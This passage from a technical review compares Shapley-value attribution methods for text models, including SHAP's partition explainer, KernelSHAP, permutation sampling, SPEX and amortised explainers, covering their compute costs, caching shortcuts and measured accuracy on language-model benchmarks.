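Small edits can therefore change the scores of words that the edit did not touch. For instance, adding an article to the example gives "a not very good film". If the model ignores "a" and the masker again merges equally good pairs from left to right, the pairs become {a, not} and {very, good}, and "film" joins the second pair. "Not" is now on its own side of the interaction, so its score changes from -1.25 to -1, and the score of "good" falls from 1 to 0.75. This could not happen with a fixed tree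 because, as Besner notes, removing a player who contributes nothing leaves the other players' scores unchanged under Winter's value. But the masker builds a new tree for every text, so small differences between the scores of two versions of a sentence may come more from the trees than from the model.

The Shapley value is the better target for comparing individual words on equal terms. For measuring the contributions of known phrases or sentences, Owen values on a tree built from those units are easier to defend. The default tree does not fully suit either purpose, but it does little harm when higher-order interactions are small and the run is complete.

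### Trees fitted to the input

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a tree that follows the structure of the input gives better explanations than a generic one. Both focus mainly on images, and neither tested text.

Rashid and colleagues compared SHAP's image tree, which repeatedly cuts the picture into rectangles, with a tree that merges neighbouring regions of similar colour. The second tree is based on the idea that pixels of similar colour in a compact region probably have similar scores. If so, dividing an unsplit region's score equally among its pixels adds little error, and the explainer needs fewer splits to isolate an object.

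Their most informative experiment used an artificial model whose output is the proportion of an object's pixels that are visible. This model is additive, so the share formula gives the same final scores for every tree, which equal the Shapley values. Any difference between the trees must therefore come from early stopping. On 574 images, the colour-based tree did better at all three budgets tested (100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations). In a further test with budgets of up to 2,000, the rectangular tree needed far more evaluations to reach similar results. This is good evidence that a suitable tree reduces the error from early stopping. The experiment can't show which tree has the better target, because the targets are the same for this model.

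The experiments on real image models are harder to interpret. The colour-based tree did best overall, but two of the four measures compare the explanation with the object's outline, which favours a tree that already follows visible outlines, whatever the model responds to. In a test on 100 images, leaving colour out of the merging rule lowered the best overlap with the object by 24%, which confirms that the tree's visual fit accounts for much of the score. Twenty graduate students also ranked four types of explanation for four images each. They put the colour-based tree first in 51% of the rankings and SHAP's rectangular tree first in 6%. They said they liked the colour-based tree's crisp, uncluttered maps, so the study measured how clear the explanations looked more than how accurate they were.

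Zhou and colleagues build the tree from the model's outputs. Their method, O-Shap, starts with regions enclosed by detected edges and merges neighbouring regions that produce similar outputs when each is shown alone. On images of everyday objects, O-Shap's average overlap with the object was 0.338, compared with 0.278 for the SHAP baseline. SHAP was better at matching the boxes drawn around objects, scoring 0.615 against 0.471. These figures compare complete methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the tree. Zhou and colleagues illustrate that effect with example heatmaps for rectangular, colour-based and output-based groups, but do not measure it.

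Zhou and colleagues also propose a test for a good tree, the positive T-property, which requires that if the model assigns a group to a category, it also assigns every larger group containing it to that category. For example, a picture that contains a dog's face should still count as a dog when more of the picture is visible. Negation prevents this in text such as "not very good film", which scores 0 although "good" has a positive score by itself. Every possible tree has the full text at the top, so no tree for this phrase can satisfy the property. The proof that O-Shap satisfies it assumes that the output for a merged region is roughly the average of the outputs for its parts. This assumption fails when words interact.

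Their merging rule would not help with the example either. The model outputs 0 for "not" alone and for "very" alone, so the rule would merge them first and separate "not" from "good", as SHAP's default tree does. In an image, similar neighbours make good groups because dividing a group's score equally among its members is nearly correct. In a sentence, words that belong together often have opposite effects, so a tree for text must be a compromise between phrases that readers recognize and groups that are safe to leave unsplit.

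## What each estimator costs as texts get longer

Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the model evaluations in a completed partition run on a balanced tree and doubles those in a permutation pass, but barely changes KernelSHAP's default budget. The table applies the formulas from the earlier sections and uses SHAP's own count for ten permutation passes.

| Evaluations | 16 tokens | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
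|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition explainer, completed run | 172 | 684 | 2,732 | 10,924 | 174,764 |
| Partition explainer, default limit | 172 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| One forward-and-reverse permutation pass | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Ten permutation passes | 340 | 660 | 1,300 | 2,580 | 10,260 |
| KernelSHAP, default | 2,080 | 2,112 | 2,176 | 2,304 | 3,072 |

The default limit of 500 evaluations is enough to complete the tree only for short texts. The quadratic formula gives a cut-off of about 27 tokens. Counting the splits in the most balanced tree gives 492 evaluations for 26 tokens and 524 for 27. If the start and end markers are each split off alone near the top of the tree, as they were in the film sentence, the cut-off falls to 13 tokens plus the two markers.

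On longer texts the explainer stops early, and beyond a certain length it cannot compute the exact Owen value of even one token. That computation requires splitting every group that contains the token, in every context. On a balanced tree this takes 2(n − 1) evaluations, which is 254 for 128 tokens and 510 for 256. The default leaves 498 evaluations for splitting, so at 256 tokens every score depends partly on equal sharing. At 512 tokens, a run that worked evenly down the tree would split the text into 16 stretches of 32 tokens, split ten of them once more, and then stop.

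Above 30 tokens, a completed partition run needs more model evaluations than ten permutation passes. It starts to need more than KernelSHAP with its default settings at about 57 tokens by the quadratic formula, or 56 by the exact count. Ten permutation passes need fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP's default up to 112 tokens, and more after that.

These crossover points compare compute and don't account for accuracy. KernelSHAP's compute barely increases with text length, but its sampling error grows because the default setting leaves only six evaluations per token at 512 tokens. Ten permutation passes produce 20 marginal contributions for every token at any text length.

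### From evaluations to seconds

The time for one evaluation also grows with the text. A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, plus attention work that grows with the square of the length. If the masker replaces hidden tokens with placeholders, every masked text is as long as the original, so doubling the text at least doubles the time per evaluation. The total time rises at least eightfold for a completed partition run, at least fourfold for a permutation pass, and a little more than twofold for KernelSHAP's default. Deleting the hidden tokens instead shortens the average masked text by about half, but the saving is smaller if short texts are padded to match longer ones in the same batch.

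A graphics processor (GPU) runs many masked texts in one batch, and the estimators differ in how easily they fill a batch. KernelSHAP can draw all its coalitions before the first model run, so every batch can be full. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, describe permutation sampling as sequential by comparison. That seems to depend on the implementation, because once the program has drawn an order, it can build all n + 1 masked texts and run them together.

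The partition explainer has a sequential step because the outputs for one group determine which group is split next. Processing a balanced tree one level at a time means evaluating 2, 8, 32 and then 128 masked texts, so the first few batches leave most of a large GPU idle. Larger batches use the hardware more efficiently but can change the scores, a trade-off that the other two estimators do not have.

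As an example, take a classifier of BERT's size that handles 60 masked texts per second at 128 tokens, roughly the rate that Yang and colleagues' KernelSHAP runs imply for restaurant reviews on one A100 GPU. Suppose it handles 15 per second at 512 tokens, because each text is four times as long. (This ignores the extra attention work, so the second column is optimistic.)

| Method | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
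|---|---|---|
| One permutation pass | 4 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Partition explainer, default limit | 8 seconds | 33 seconds |
| KernelSHAP, default | 38 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
| Ten permutation passes | 43 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Partition explainer, completed run | 3 minutes | 3.2 hours |

The partition explainer is fast on long texts because its default limit stops it before it finishes the tree. At 512 tokens it is the fastest of the five with that limit, but by far the slowest if it has to finish. Under the same assumptions, explaining 10,000 reviews of 128 tokens would take 23 hours with the partition default, 4.4 days with KernelSHAP's default and 21 days with completed partition runs.

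If the model is accessed through a paid API, the number of tokens processed matters more than the running time. With its default settings, KernelSHAP sends about 1.6 million input tokens to explain one 512-token text, assuming that placeholders keep every masked text at full length.

### Scoring a fixed answer or generating a new one

For a model that generates text, the amount of computation per evaluation depends on the value function. One option is to measure how probable the original answer is after each masked prompt. This takes a single pass over the prompt and answer together, which gives the log probability of every answer token. The other option is to generate a new answer each time, which takes one step per token, and the steps must run in order.

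Suppose scoring a fixed answer takes 0.1 seconds and generating a new 50-token answer takes 1.5 seconds. An explanation that uses 500 evaluations takes 50 seconds with the fixed answer and 12.5 minutes with new ones. KernelSHAP's default number of evaluations for a 128-token prompt takes just under four minutes with the fixed answer and just under an hour with new ones.

A new answer also has to be turned into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare it with the original answer using measures such as the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, each of which requires running a second model. They recommend using log probabilities when these are available. But the interface must be able to return them for any token in the vocabulary, because hiding part of the prompt can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens are no longer among the few most likely.

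Scoring a fixed answer also lets KernelSHAP and permutation sampling explain each answer token separately from the same set of evaluations, because one pass covers all the tokens. A six-token answer needs no more evaluations than a one-token answer. With the partition explainer, the answer tokens would have to share one evaluation budget, as the classes of a classifier do.

### Passages first, then words

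The simplest way to reduce compute is to score fewer units. Treating every four tokens as one phrase divides the compute for a completed partition run by about 16 and for a permutation pass by four. In Cao and colleagues' training runs on a summarization task, phrase-level Owen values gave more reward per GPU-hour than a low-compute method based on attention weights, while token-level values gave less. The comparison shows only one run per method.

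Phrase or sentence scores may be too coarse for a reader who wants to know which word mattered. Several methods therefore score large units first and spend the rest of the budget inside the important ones. TextGenSHAP, the method of Enouen and colleagues, does this for questions answered from long documents:

1. Reveal whole passages in random orders. Whenever the model's answer changes, credit the new answer to the passage just revealed.
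2. Select the passages whose share of the credit reaches a threshold, which was 10% or 30% in the speed tests.
3. Draw new random orders. Reveal the other passages whole, as before, but reveal the selected ones piece by piece.

The experiments used three tiers: passages, sentences and words. For a text of ten passages, each with six 25-word sentences, revealing all 1,500 words one by one in 100 random orders takes about 150,000 evaluations. If two passages and three sentences are important, the passage tier takes 1,000 evaluations, the sentence tier 2,000 and the word tier 9,200. The total is 12,200, about a twelfth as many as without tiers.

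TextGenSHAP keeps the tokens of a passage together in every permutation, so it estimates a kind of Owen value. Its value function is unusual because a token gets credit only for raising an answer's probability. The scores are therefore not interchangeable with the Shapley values of a log probability, even with unlimited sampling.

The threshold can exclude relevant passages when they repeat one another. If five passages each contain enough to produce the right answer, whichever appears first in an ordering gets all the credit, so each averages 20%. A threshold of 30% would exclude all five, and the explanation would not identify the words that the answer came from. A lower threshold avoids this but requires more evaluations.

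Most of the remaining time goes into generating answers, and Enouen and colleagues reduce it with speculative decoding, which doesn't change the result. Their program keeps a tree of all the answers seen so far. For each new masked input, a single decoder call checks whether the model's answer is already in the tree. If it is, that evaluation is finished. Otherwise the model generates its answer token by token and the program adds it to the tree. This works well because most masked versions of a prompt lead to one of a few answers.

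On one A100 GPU, with ten documents and 100 random orders, ordinary permutation sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question for two T5-family models. The tiers and speculative decoding together reduced this to about an hour or less. With only ten orders, the time for the larger model, T5-XXL, fell from about two hours to five minutes. Document-level scores took less than ten seconds for a third model, which encodes each passage separately, so the program can encode the passages once and rerun only the decoder for each coalition.

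Fewer orders may be enough if the user only needs to rank passages. Enouen and colleagues used the scores to re-rank retrieved passages and measured the area under the recall curve. It rose from 84.2 without explanations to 87.5 with ten orders and 88.5 with 100, so ten orders gave about three quarters of the gain from 100 with a tenth of the work. This result is weak evidence about word scores, which are harder to estimate because each word usually has a much smaller effect.

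MExGen, from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, refines its units in a similar way but uses attribution methods whose cost is proportional to the number of units. It first scores the sentences. For summaries, it then divides at most three of the highest-scoring sentences into phrases of up to ten words and scores the mixture of sentences and phrases. For question answering, it divides only the top sentence, into words. The framework offers three ways to compute the scores:

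- Leave-one-out hides each unit by itself and records how far the output falls, which takes one evaluation per unit plus one for the full text.
- C-LIME hides up to three units at a time and fits a linear regression to the outputs, with ten evaluations per unit.
- L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over coalitions that hide at most two of its four nearest neighbours. This takes 22 evaluations per unit if nothing is shared, but only about nine per unit are distinct.

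For an article of 20 sentences, C-LIME uses 200 evaluations in the first round. If three of the sentences divide into five phrases each, the second round has 32 units and uses 320 more evaluations. The total of 520 is close to the partition explainer's default limit, and C-LIME gives every unit its own score.

None of the three methods estimates the Shapley value of the whole text. They all keep most of the text visible, so they describe how the model behaves near the original input, and L-SHAP cannot detect an interaction between distant sentences. The next section covers how well their rankings match the model's behaviour. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report a total of 100 to 200 GPU-hours for all their experiments but no time per text, so we have to judge MExGen's speed by its evaluation counts.

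The source code of mllm_shap, a package for models that handle both text and audio, applies the same idea. It never puts text and audio tokens in one group. It divides a large group into subgroups, scores them, and repeats this within each subgroup until no group has more than ten tokens. By default it computes exact Shapley values within each group. A text of 100 tokens ends up in 16 groups of six or seven, which together need about 1,300 evaluations.

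To reduce computation further, the user can combine the package with a sampling estimator and sample a share of each group's coalitions that depends on the group's score, with a minimum of 10%. The package multiplies each token's score within its group by the scores of the groups above it, and skips groups that score exactly zero. Min-max normalization is strongly recommended in the code, and its usual form sets the lowest score to zero. If this version does the same, the package would skip the lowest-scoring subgroup at every level, however important its individual words are. The package's count of skipped subgroups is therefore worth checking.

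### Reusing work between masked texts

The masked versions of a text share much of their wording, so a model that processes each one from scratch repeats a lot of computation. Decoder-only language models process tokens from left to right and store intermediate results in a key-value cache, which another text with the same beginning can reuse. However, *KVShareArena* (2026) explains that this standard prefix caching needs an exact match, so results after the first change can't be reused.

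Prefix caching helps most when a long, fixed instruction comes before the tokens to be explained. It helps much less within those tokens, because two random coalitions that each show about half of them agree, on average, on only one token before they first differ. A permutation pass benefits more, because consecutive texts differ in a single token at a random position, with about half the text before it on average. However, the program must then run the texts in order, which gives up the benefit of large batches. BERT-style models cannot use prefix caching, because their representation of each token also depends on the tokens after it.

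*TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model for tables that reads a whole training table before making each prediction. This table makes up most of the input and is the same for every coalition, so caching it speeds up the computation of SHAP values by orders of magnitude at 1,024 coalitions. The closest equivalent in text is a prompt with many worked examples followed by a short question, where only the question needs explaining.

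Newer systems also reuse a passage's cache after the text before it has changed. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, tested this on a simulated stream of requests that shared retrieved documents. With 30 GB of storage, 63.9% of tokens came from the cache, compared with 3.3% under prefix caching. Output quality was largely maintained for summaries and questions about a single document, but declined for reasoning across documents.

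This weakness matters more for explanations than for ordinary use. A passage's stored results do not reflect the passages that now come before it, so the shortcut can distort the interaction effects that Shapley values are supposed to divide among passages. Extra sampling cannot correct this distortion because the shortcut changes the value function itself. Ikeda and colleagues tested question answering and summarization, not explanations, so anyone who uses such a cache for Shapley values should first compare some cached outputs with full runs.

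*Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gets more information from each pass through a decoder-only classifier. The classifier's prediction at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so its prediction after the fifth token can serve as the output with only the first five tokens visible. A single pass over n tokens therefore yields up to n such outputs with almost no extra computation. Taking the differences between consecutive predictions amounts to permutation sampling with one order, the reading order.

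One order is a poor sample, so the better version of the method runs the model on many masked texts, collects the intermediate predictions from each, and fits KernelSHAP's regression to all of them. The coalitions from one pass are nested, and early tokens appear in more of them than late ones. To compensate, Kariyappa and colleagues choose masks that bring the coalition sizes close to KernelSHAP's distribution, then correct the remaining mismatch by reweighting. With 2n passes for each method, theirs ranked the input units better than KernelSHAP on all seven classification tasks. The main uncertainty is whether intermediate predictions can stand in for final ones, since a classifier trained to predict at the end of a text may behave differently in the middle.

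### Searching for the interactions directly

If a small number of interaction terms explains most of a model's output, finding those terms may be cheaper than averaging over coalitions. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, does this with a Fourier transform of the value function. The transform writes v(S) as a sum of terms F(T), each of which changes sign whenever one more token of the set T becomes visible:

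$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|T\cap S|}F(T),\qquad \phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

The second formula gives the Shapley values once the terms are known. As tokens appear in a random order, each member of T flips the sign of T's term, and each is equally likely to cause any given flip. The flips alternate in direction, so they cancel on average if T has an even number of members. If the number is odd, one flip is left over, and its effect is divided equally among the members.

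SPEX chooses its masks so that each important term leaves a recognizable pattern in the outputs, then identifies the terms with an algorithm from error-correcting codes. The number of masks is about

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\cdot\log_2 n$$

Here C is the number of independent mask designs, b sets the size of each design, and t is roughly the largest interaction the method can identify. With the published settings (C = 3, b = 8, t = 5), SPEX needs about 27,000 evaluations at 128 features and 35,000 at 512. The number grows slowly with length, and Kang and colleagues used the method on inputs of up to about 1,000 features. All the masks can be evaluated in parallel. At 512 tokens, SPEX needs about a fifth as many evaluations as a completed partition run, but more than ten times as many as KernelSHAP's default.

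Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the computation needed by using a pattern they observed in language models. A strong interaction among several words usually comes with strong interactions among subsets of those words. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature from a strong interaction were also among the strongest interactions. Decision trees learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

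The method matched SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations. It ran only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the larger image-and-text model CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup is therefore larger for slower models. Butler and colleagues tested the method with between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n evaluations for n features, which is 1,792 to 7,168 evaluations for 128 features and 9,216 to 36,864 for 512.

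Both methods are more useful for finding interactions than for scoring individual tokens. Their main accuracy measure is how well the recovered terms predict the model's output on random masks. ProxySPEX draws every coalition with equal probability, so for a 512-word text, about 95% of the masks leave between 233 and 279 words visible. It almost never samples nearly empty or nearly full texts, which have a large weight in the Shapley value. A good fit on half-masked texts may therefore not guarantee accurate Shapley values.

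### Moving the cost to training

An amortised explainer is a second model that learns to predict the scores directly from the text. An ordinary estimator first computes reliable scores for a set of training texts. Once trained, the second model explains a new text in a single run. Yang and colleagues built one from BERT, using scores from 25 random token orders as the training targets. It took less than 50 milliseconds per text, and about 5,000 training texts were enough for good performance on restaurant reviews.

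The speed came with a loss of accuracy. On restaurant reviews, the amortised model's predicted scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reference scores, compared with 0.51 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP. The reference scores came from the same sampling method as the training targets, which may favour the amortised model somewhat.

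Computing the training scores takes about three minutes per review, so 5,000 reviews take roughly 255 GPU-hours, as much as running KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples on about 27,500 reviews. An amortised explainer therefore makes sense when the classifier is stable and users need very large numbers of explanations. The scores are specific to one classifier, so a new version requires new training scores. The explainer can be used on a different kind of text, but it is less reliable there. After training on restaurant reviews, it reached a correlation of about 0.50 on film reviews, and Yang and colleagues advise against relying on such results without checking them.

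Predictions can also serve as a starting point for permutation sampling. On restaurant reviews, adding the prediction raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.64 with two sampled orders, but only from 0.69 to 0.71 with five. The published algorithm adds the prediction to the results of m orders but divides the total by m instead of m + 1. With two orders, this makes the scores add up to about one and a half times the correct total. Dividing by m + 1 would correct the sizes of the scores without changing their ranking.

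## Measured comparisons on text models

KernelSHAP and permutation sampling approach the Shapley value as the budget grows, while a completed partition run returns Owen values. Experiments are needed to measure the errors on real language models at practical budgets. Before comparing results, a reader should check whether the estimators had equal numbers of model evaluations, what served as the correct answer, and whether they all estimated the same quantity.

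### Agreement between random seeds

In 2023, Yang and colleagues measured how much token rankings vary when only the random seed changes. They explained two BERT classifiers, one for restaurant reviews (Yelp-Polarity) and one for sentence pairs (MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies the other). They ran every setting with five seeds on 500 texts from each dataset, which took more than 2,000 hours on one A100 GPU. The two estimators they tested came from Captum, an open-source explanation library, and estimated the same Shapley values because every run replaced hidden tokens with padding tokens. They compared each estimator only with its own reruns, so they didn't need to know the correct ranking.

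| Setting | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top five in common | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top five in common | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
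| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. With 25 samples, KernelSHAP is close to guessing: two random rankings of a 60-token review have 0.42 of their top five tokens in common on average, and the measured figure was 0.43. With 2,000 samples, which is close to the SHAP library's default, about half of the top five still change from one seed to the next. (The paper's introduction gives 183 seconds as KernelSHAP's running time, but the results table assigns that time to permutation sampling.)

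The budgets in this table are in different units. A budget of 25 is 25 coalitions for KernelSHAP, but 25 complete orders for permutation sampling. For a text of n tokens, 25 orders take about 25n evaluations, which is 1,000 for 40 tokens and 3,200 for 128. MNLI sentence pairs are usually a few dozen tokens long, so 25 orders should need fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples, yet permutation sampling produced much more stable rankings.

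The running times favour KernelSHAP instead. With 8,000 samples it was as stable as permutation sampling on MNLI and took 30% less time. Permutation sampling seems to have been far slower than its evaluation count implies. KernelSHAP processed 90 to 100 masked sentence pairs a second in its longer runs. At that rate, the 128 seconds that permutation sampling took would allow about 12,000 evaluations, enough for 25 orders of nearly 500 tokens. Either each evaluation took longer under permutation sampling, or the program also stepped through padding positions. The experiment therefore doesn't show which estimator is more stable at an equal budget.

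The comparison also depends on the stability measure. On the reviews, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples had a lower rank correlation than permutation sampling but agreed slightly better on the top five tokens. The two measures probably differ because the correlation covers every token, including the many that hardly affect the output. Permutation sampling gives a token with no effect a score of exactly zero, whereas KernelSHAP gives it a small random score, so the bottom of its ranking changes with every seed. Someone who reads only the top few tokens therefore has less reason to prefer permutation sampling than the correlations suggest.

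### Why a low squared error can hide an unstable ranking

Yang and colleagues also compared reruns by mean squared error, but this was a poor guide to stability. On the reviews, KernelSHAP with 25 samples had an error that rounds to 0.00, although the rankings from different runs were almost unrelated. With 200 samples, the rankings agreed a little better, but the error rose to 0.82.

Squared error depends on the size of the scores. When there are fewer samples than tokens, many sets of scores fit the outputs equally well. A solver biased toward small scores then returns values near zero in every run, ranked more or less at random. When the number of samples is close to the number of tokens, the regression has barely enough equations, and small differences between samples can produce very large scores. This may explain the jump at 200 samples, though Yang and colleagues did not test it.

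Even a mean squared error of 0.01 can be large. If the output is a probability and the review has 100 tokens, the scores must add up to a change of at most 1, so they average at most 0.01 per token. The error corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1 per token, which is ten times that average. Squared errors are easier to interpret when divided by the sum of the squared Shapley values.

### Longer texts and an approximate reference

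On both datasets, stability fell as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to single words and short phrases that can change the predicted label. A longer text contains more such phrases, and a fixed number of samples is less likely to include the coalitions that reveal each one's effect. Longer texts also have more tokens with nearly equal scores, which a little noise can reorder.

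Exact Shapley values could not feasibly be computed for these texts, so accuracy was measured against scores from 25 permutation orders. KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples had a rank correlation of 0.70 with this reference on the reviews and 0.74 on the sentence pairs. With 200 samples, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.35. With the review classifier applied to SST-2, a set of mostly short film-review sentences, 100 samples gave a correlation of 0.46, which again suggests that short texts are much easier.

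The reference is noisy as well, so these figures understate KernelSHAP's accuracy. If two estimators scatter independently around the same values, the correlation between them should be roughly the geometric mean of their correlations with their own reruns. (The rule is for ordinary correlations and only approximate for ranks.)

| KernelSHAP samples | Yelp: expected | Yelp: measured | MNLI: expected | MNLI: measured |
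|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

At 2,000 samples and above, the measured figures are close to the expected ones, as they should be if both estimators are approaching the same Shapley values and most of their disagreement is random error. By the same rule, even exact Shapley values would correlate with the reference at only about 0.92 on the reviews and 0.87 on the sentence pairs.

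### Errors against exact Shapley values

Rundel and colleagues compare KernelSHAP and permutation sampling more cleanly. Their benchmark for the ShapleyOG method includes 30 film-review texts of 14 tokens each, for which the exact Shapley values of DistilBERT's output are known. Every estimator had the same target and the same number of evaluations. The table gives the squared error as a percentage of the sum of the squared Shapley values, averaged over the 30 texts with a geometric mean.

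| Evaluations | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 9.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| KernelSHAP without pairs | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| Leverage SHAP | 2.4 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.033 | 0.0076 |

KernelSHAP's error was about a third of permutation sampling's at 256 evaluations and about a fifteenth at 8,192. The widening gap is probably due in large part to the short texts. Permutation sampling's error fell 31-fold while the budget grew 32-fold, which is the usual Monte Carlo rate. KernelSHAP's fell 170-fold, because 8,192 evaluations cover half of all the coalitions and the regression is then close to the exact calculation. Covering half the coalitions is impossible for a text of 100 tokens, so the small-budget columns are the better guide to longer texts.

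The same benchmark gives a reason for caution even there. Five of its other tests explain tree models on tables with 64 to 111 features, about as many as a paragraph has tokens. Unpaired KernelSHAP did worse than permutation sampling on all five at every budget, with errors between 1.6 and 5 times as large. The results at 2,048 evaluations, on the same percentage scale, were:

| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP without pairs | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP |
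|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 64 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Superconductivity | 81 | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| NATICUSdroid | 86 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.043 |
| Crime | 101 | 1.6 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| MIC | 111 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.17 |

Leverage SHAP, which also fits a linear regression but chooses its coalitions differently, had errors 5 to 10 times smaller than those of permutation sampling on these datasets. Unpaired KernelSHAP's weakness therefore seems to come from how it samples coalitions, not from its use of regression. Musco and Witter drew a similar conclusion from their own tabular tests, where the basic version of KernelSHAP had the highest error in every setting.

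Rundel and colleagues used shapiq's implementations with their default settings, whereas SHAP's own KernelSHAP uses pairs. If its error were twice that of Leverage SHAP, as in the tests by Musco and Witter, it would still be more accurate than permutation sampling on the five wide datasets at 2,048 evaluations, provided the user turned off its ten-feature limit. However, SHAP's permutation explainer also pairs each order with its reverse, which may make it more accurate than the version in the benchmark. Neither table compares the two explainers as SHAP users would run them.

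For text models, there is good evidence that a regression estimator is more accurate than permutation sampling on inputs of 14 tokens. The evidence for inputs of 100 tokens comes from tree models on tabular data, where regression was more accurate only when the coalitions were well chosen. The MNLI results of Yang and colleagues fit this pattern if their 25 permutations took about 1,000 evaluations, since their formula for KernelSHAP samples coalitions independently rather than in pairs.

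### Exact answers for longer texts

Exhaustive computation stops being practical at about 20 tokens, but some models allow exact Shapley values for long texts. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes them for models whose output is a weighted sum of products with one factor per feature. For these models, the sum over all coalitions becomes an integral of a polynomial in one variable, which can be calculated exactly by evaluating the polynomial at a limited number of points.

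In one test, the method explained a support vector classifier's predictions on 100 texts from five datasets. The classifier has 5,000 features, each recording how prominent one vocabulary item is in the text. Explaining a text typically took 0.4 to 4.9 seconds on a GPU, with errors below one part in a billion. Scores this precise could serve as reference values for testing sampling estimators on long texts.

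Such a test would mainly show how sampling error grows with the number of features. It would still reveal little about transformers, because the classifier's features ignore word order, so "not good" and "good, not" have the same features, and because hiding a feature means dropping its factor from the product instead of masking a word in a sentence.

### Deletion tests of the partition explainer

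None of the experiments above include the partition explainer. Its main test on language models comes from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who compared it with the three methods in their MExGen framework, C-LIME, L-SHAP and leave-one-out. They used the first 100 test articles from each of two news-summarization datasets (XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail) and 200 questions from SQuAD, where a model answers each question from a paragraph of text.

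Monteiro Paes and colleagues had no exact scores to compare with, so they used a deletion test. The test removes parts of the input in order of score, highest first, and records how far the output falls after each removal. A larger area under the resulting curve counts as better. Because the methods score units of different lengths, the researchers ranked units by score per token and measured the area over the first 20% of tokens removed.

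| Dataset and model | Partition explainer | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME and L-SHAP beat the partition explainer in all five rows. The margins are large only for DistilBart, a small summarization model, where C-LIME's area was 37% to 39% larger than the partition explainer's. In the other three rows, it was 3% to 7% larger. Even leave-one-out, the simplest method, beat the partition explainer in three of the five rows.

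The partition explainer got roughly as many model queries as L-SHAP or C-LIME, whichever used more. But a few hundred queries are far too few to complete the tree for a news article, so it almost certainly stopped early and divided much of the credit equally within groups. MExGen's methods instead used their queries on a few dozen sentences, phrases or words and gave each its own score.

The partition explainer scored each token of the generated answer separately, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues added up the scores, which may have put the explainer at a further disadvantage. They justify the sum by the linearity of Shapley values, but a partition run that stops early isn't linear. Explaining the total log probability as a single number would have used the whole budget on the quantity being tested.

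C-LIME and the partition explainer were closer in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, who compared explanations of DistilBart summaries of XSUM articles. The survey found no significant difference between the two methods, either in how well the explanations seemed to account for the summary or in which ones people preferred. Practitioners rated L-SHAP significantly below C-LIME, although the two had the same deletion score on that model and dataset. These ratings measure how convincing an explanation looks, so they can't show which scores are correct, but they do show that a deletion score poorly predicts users' opinions.

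### What deletion and insertion tests measure

An insertion test instead starts with the fully masked text and reveals tokens in order of their scores. In SHAP's benchmarking tool, "keep positive" reveals the highest-scoring tokens first, which should make the output rise quickly, and "keep negative" reveals the lowest-scoring tokens first, which should make it fall quickly.

Both kinds of test check whether a ranking finds tokens that change the output when someone removes or reveals them, not whether the scores are close to the Shapley values. In "not very good film", the exact Shapley values rank the words as good, very, film, not. The partition explainer's `fixed_context=1` shortcut gave -2 to "not", 1 to "very" and 0.5 each to "good" and "film". If the tie is broken by putting "film" ahead of "good", the shortcut's ranking is very, film, good, not.

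| Scores | Order | Output as words are deleted | Output as words are revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
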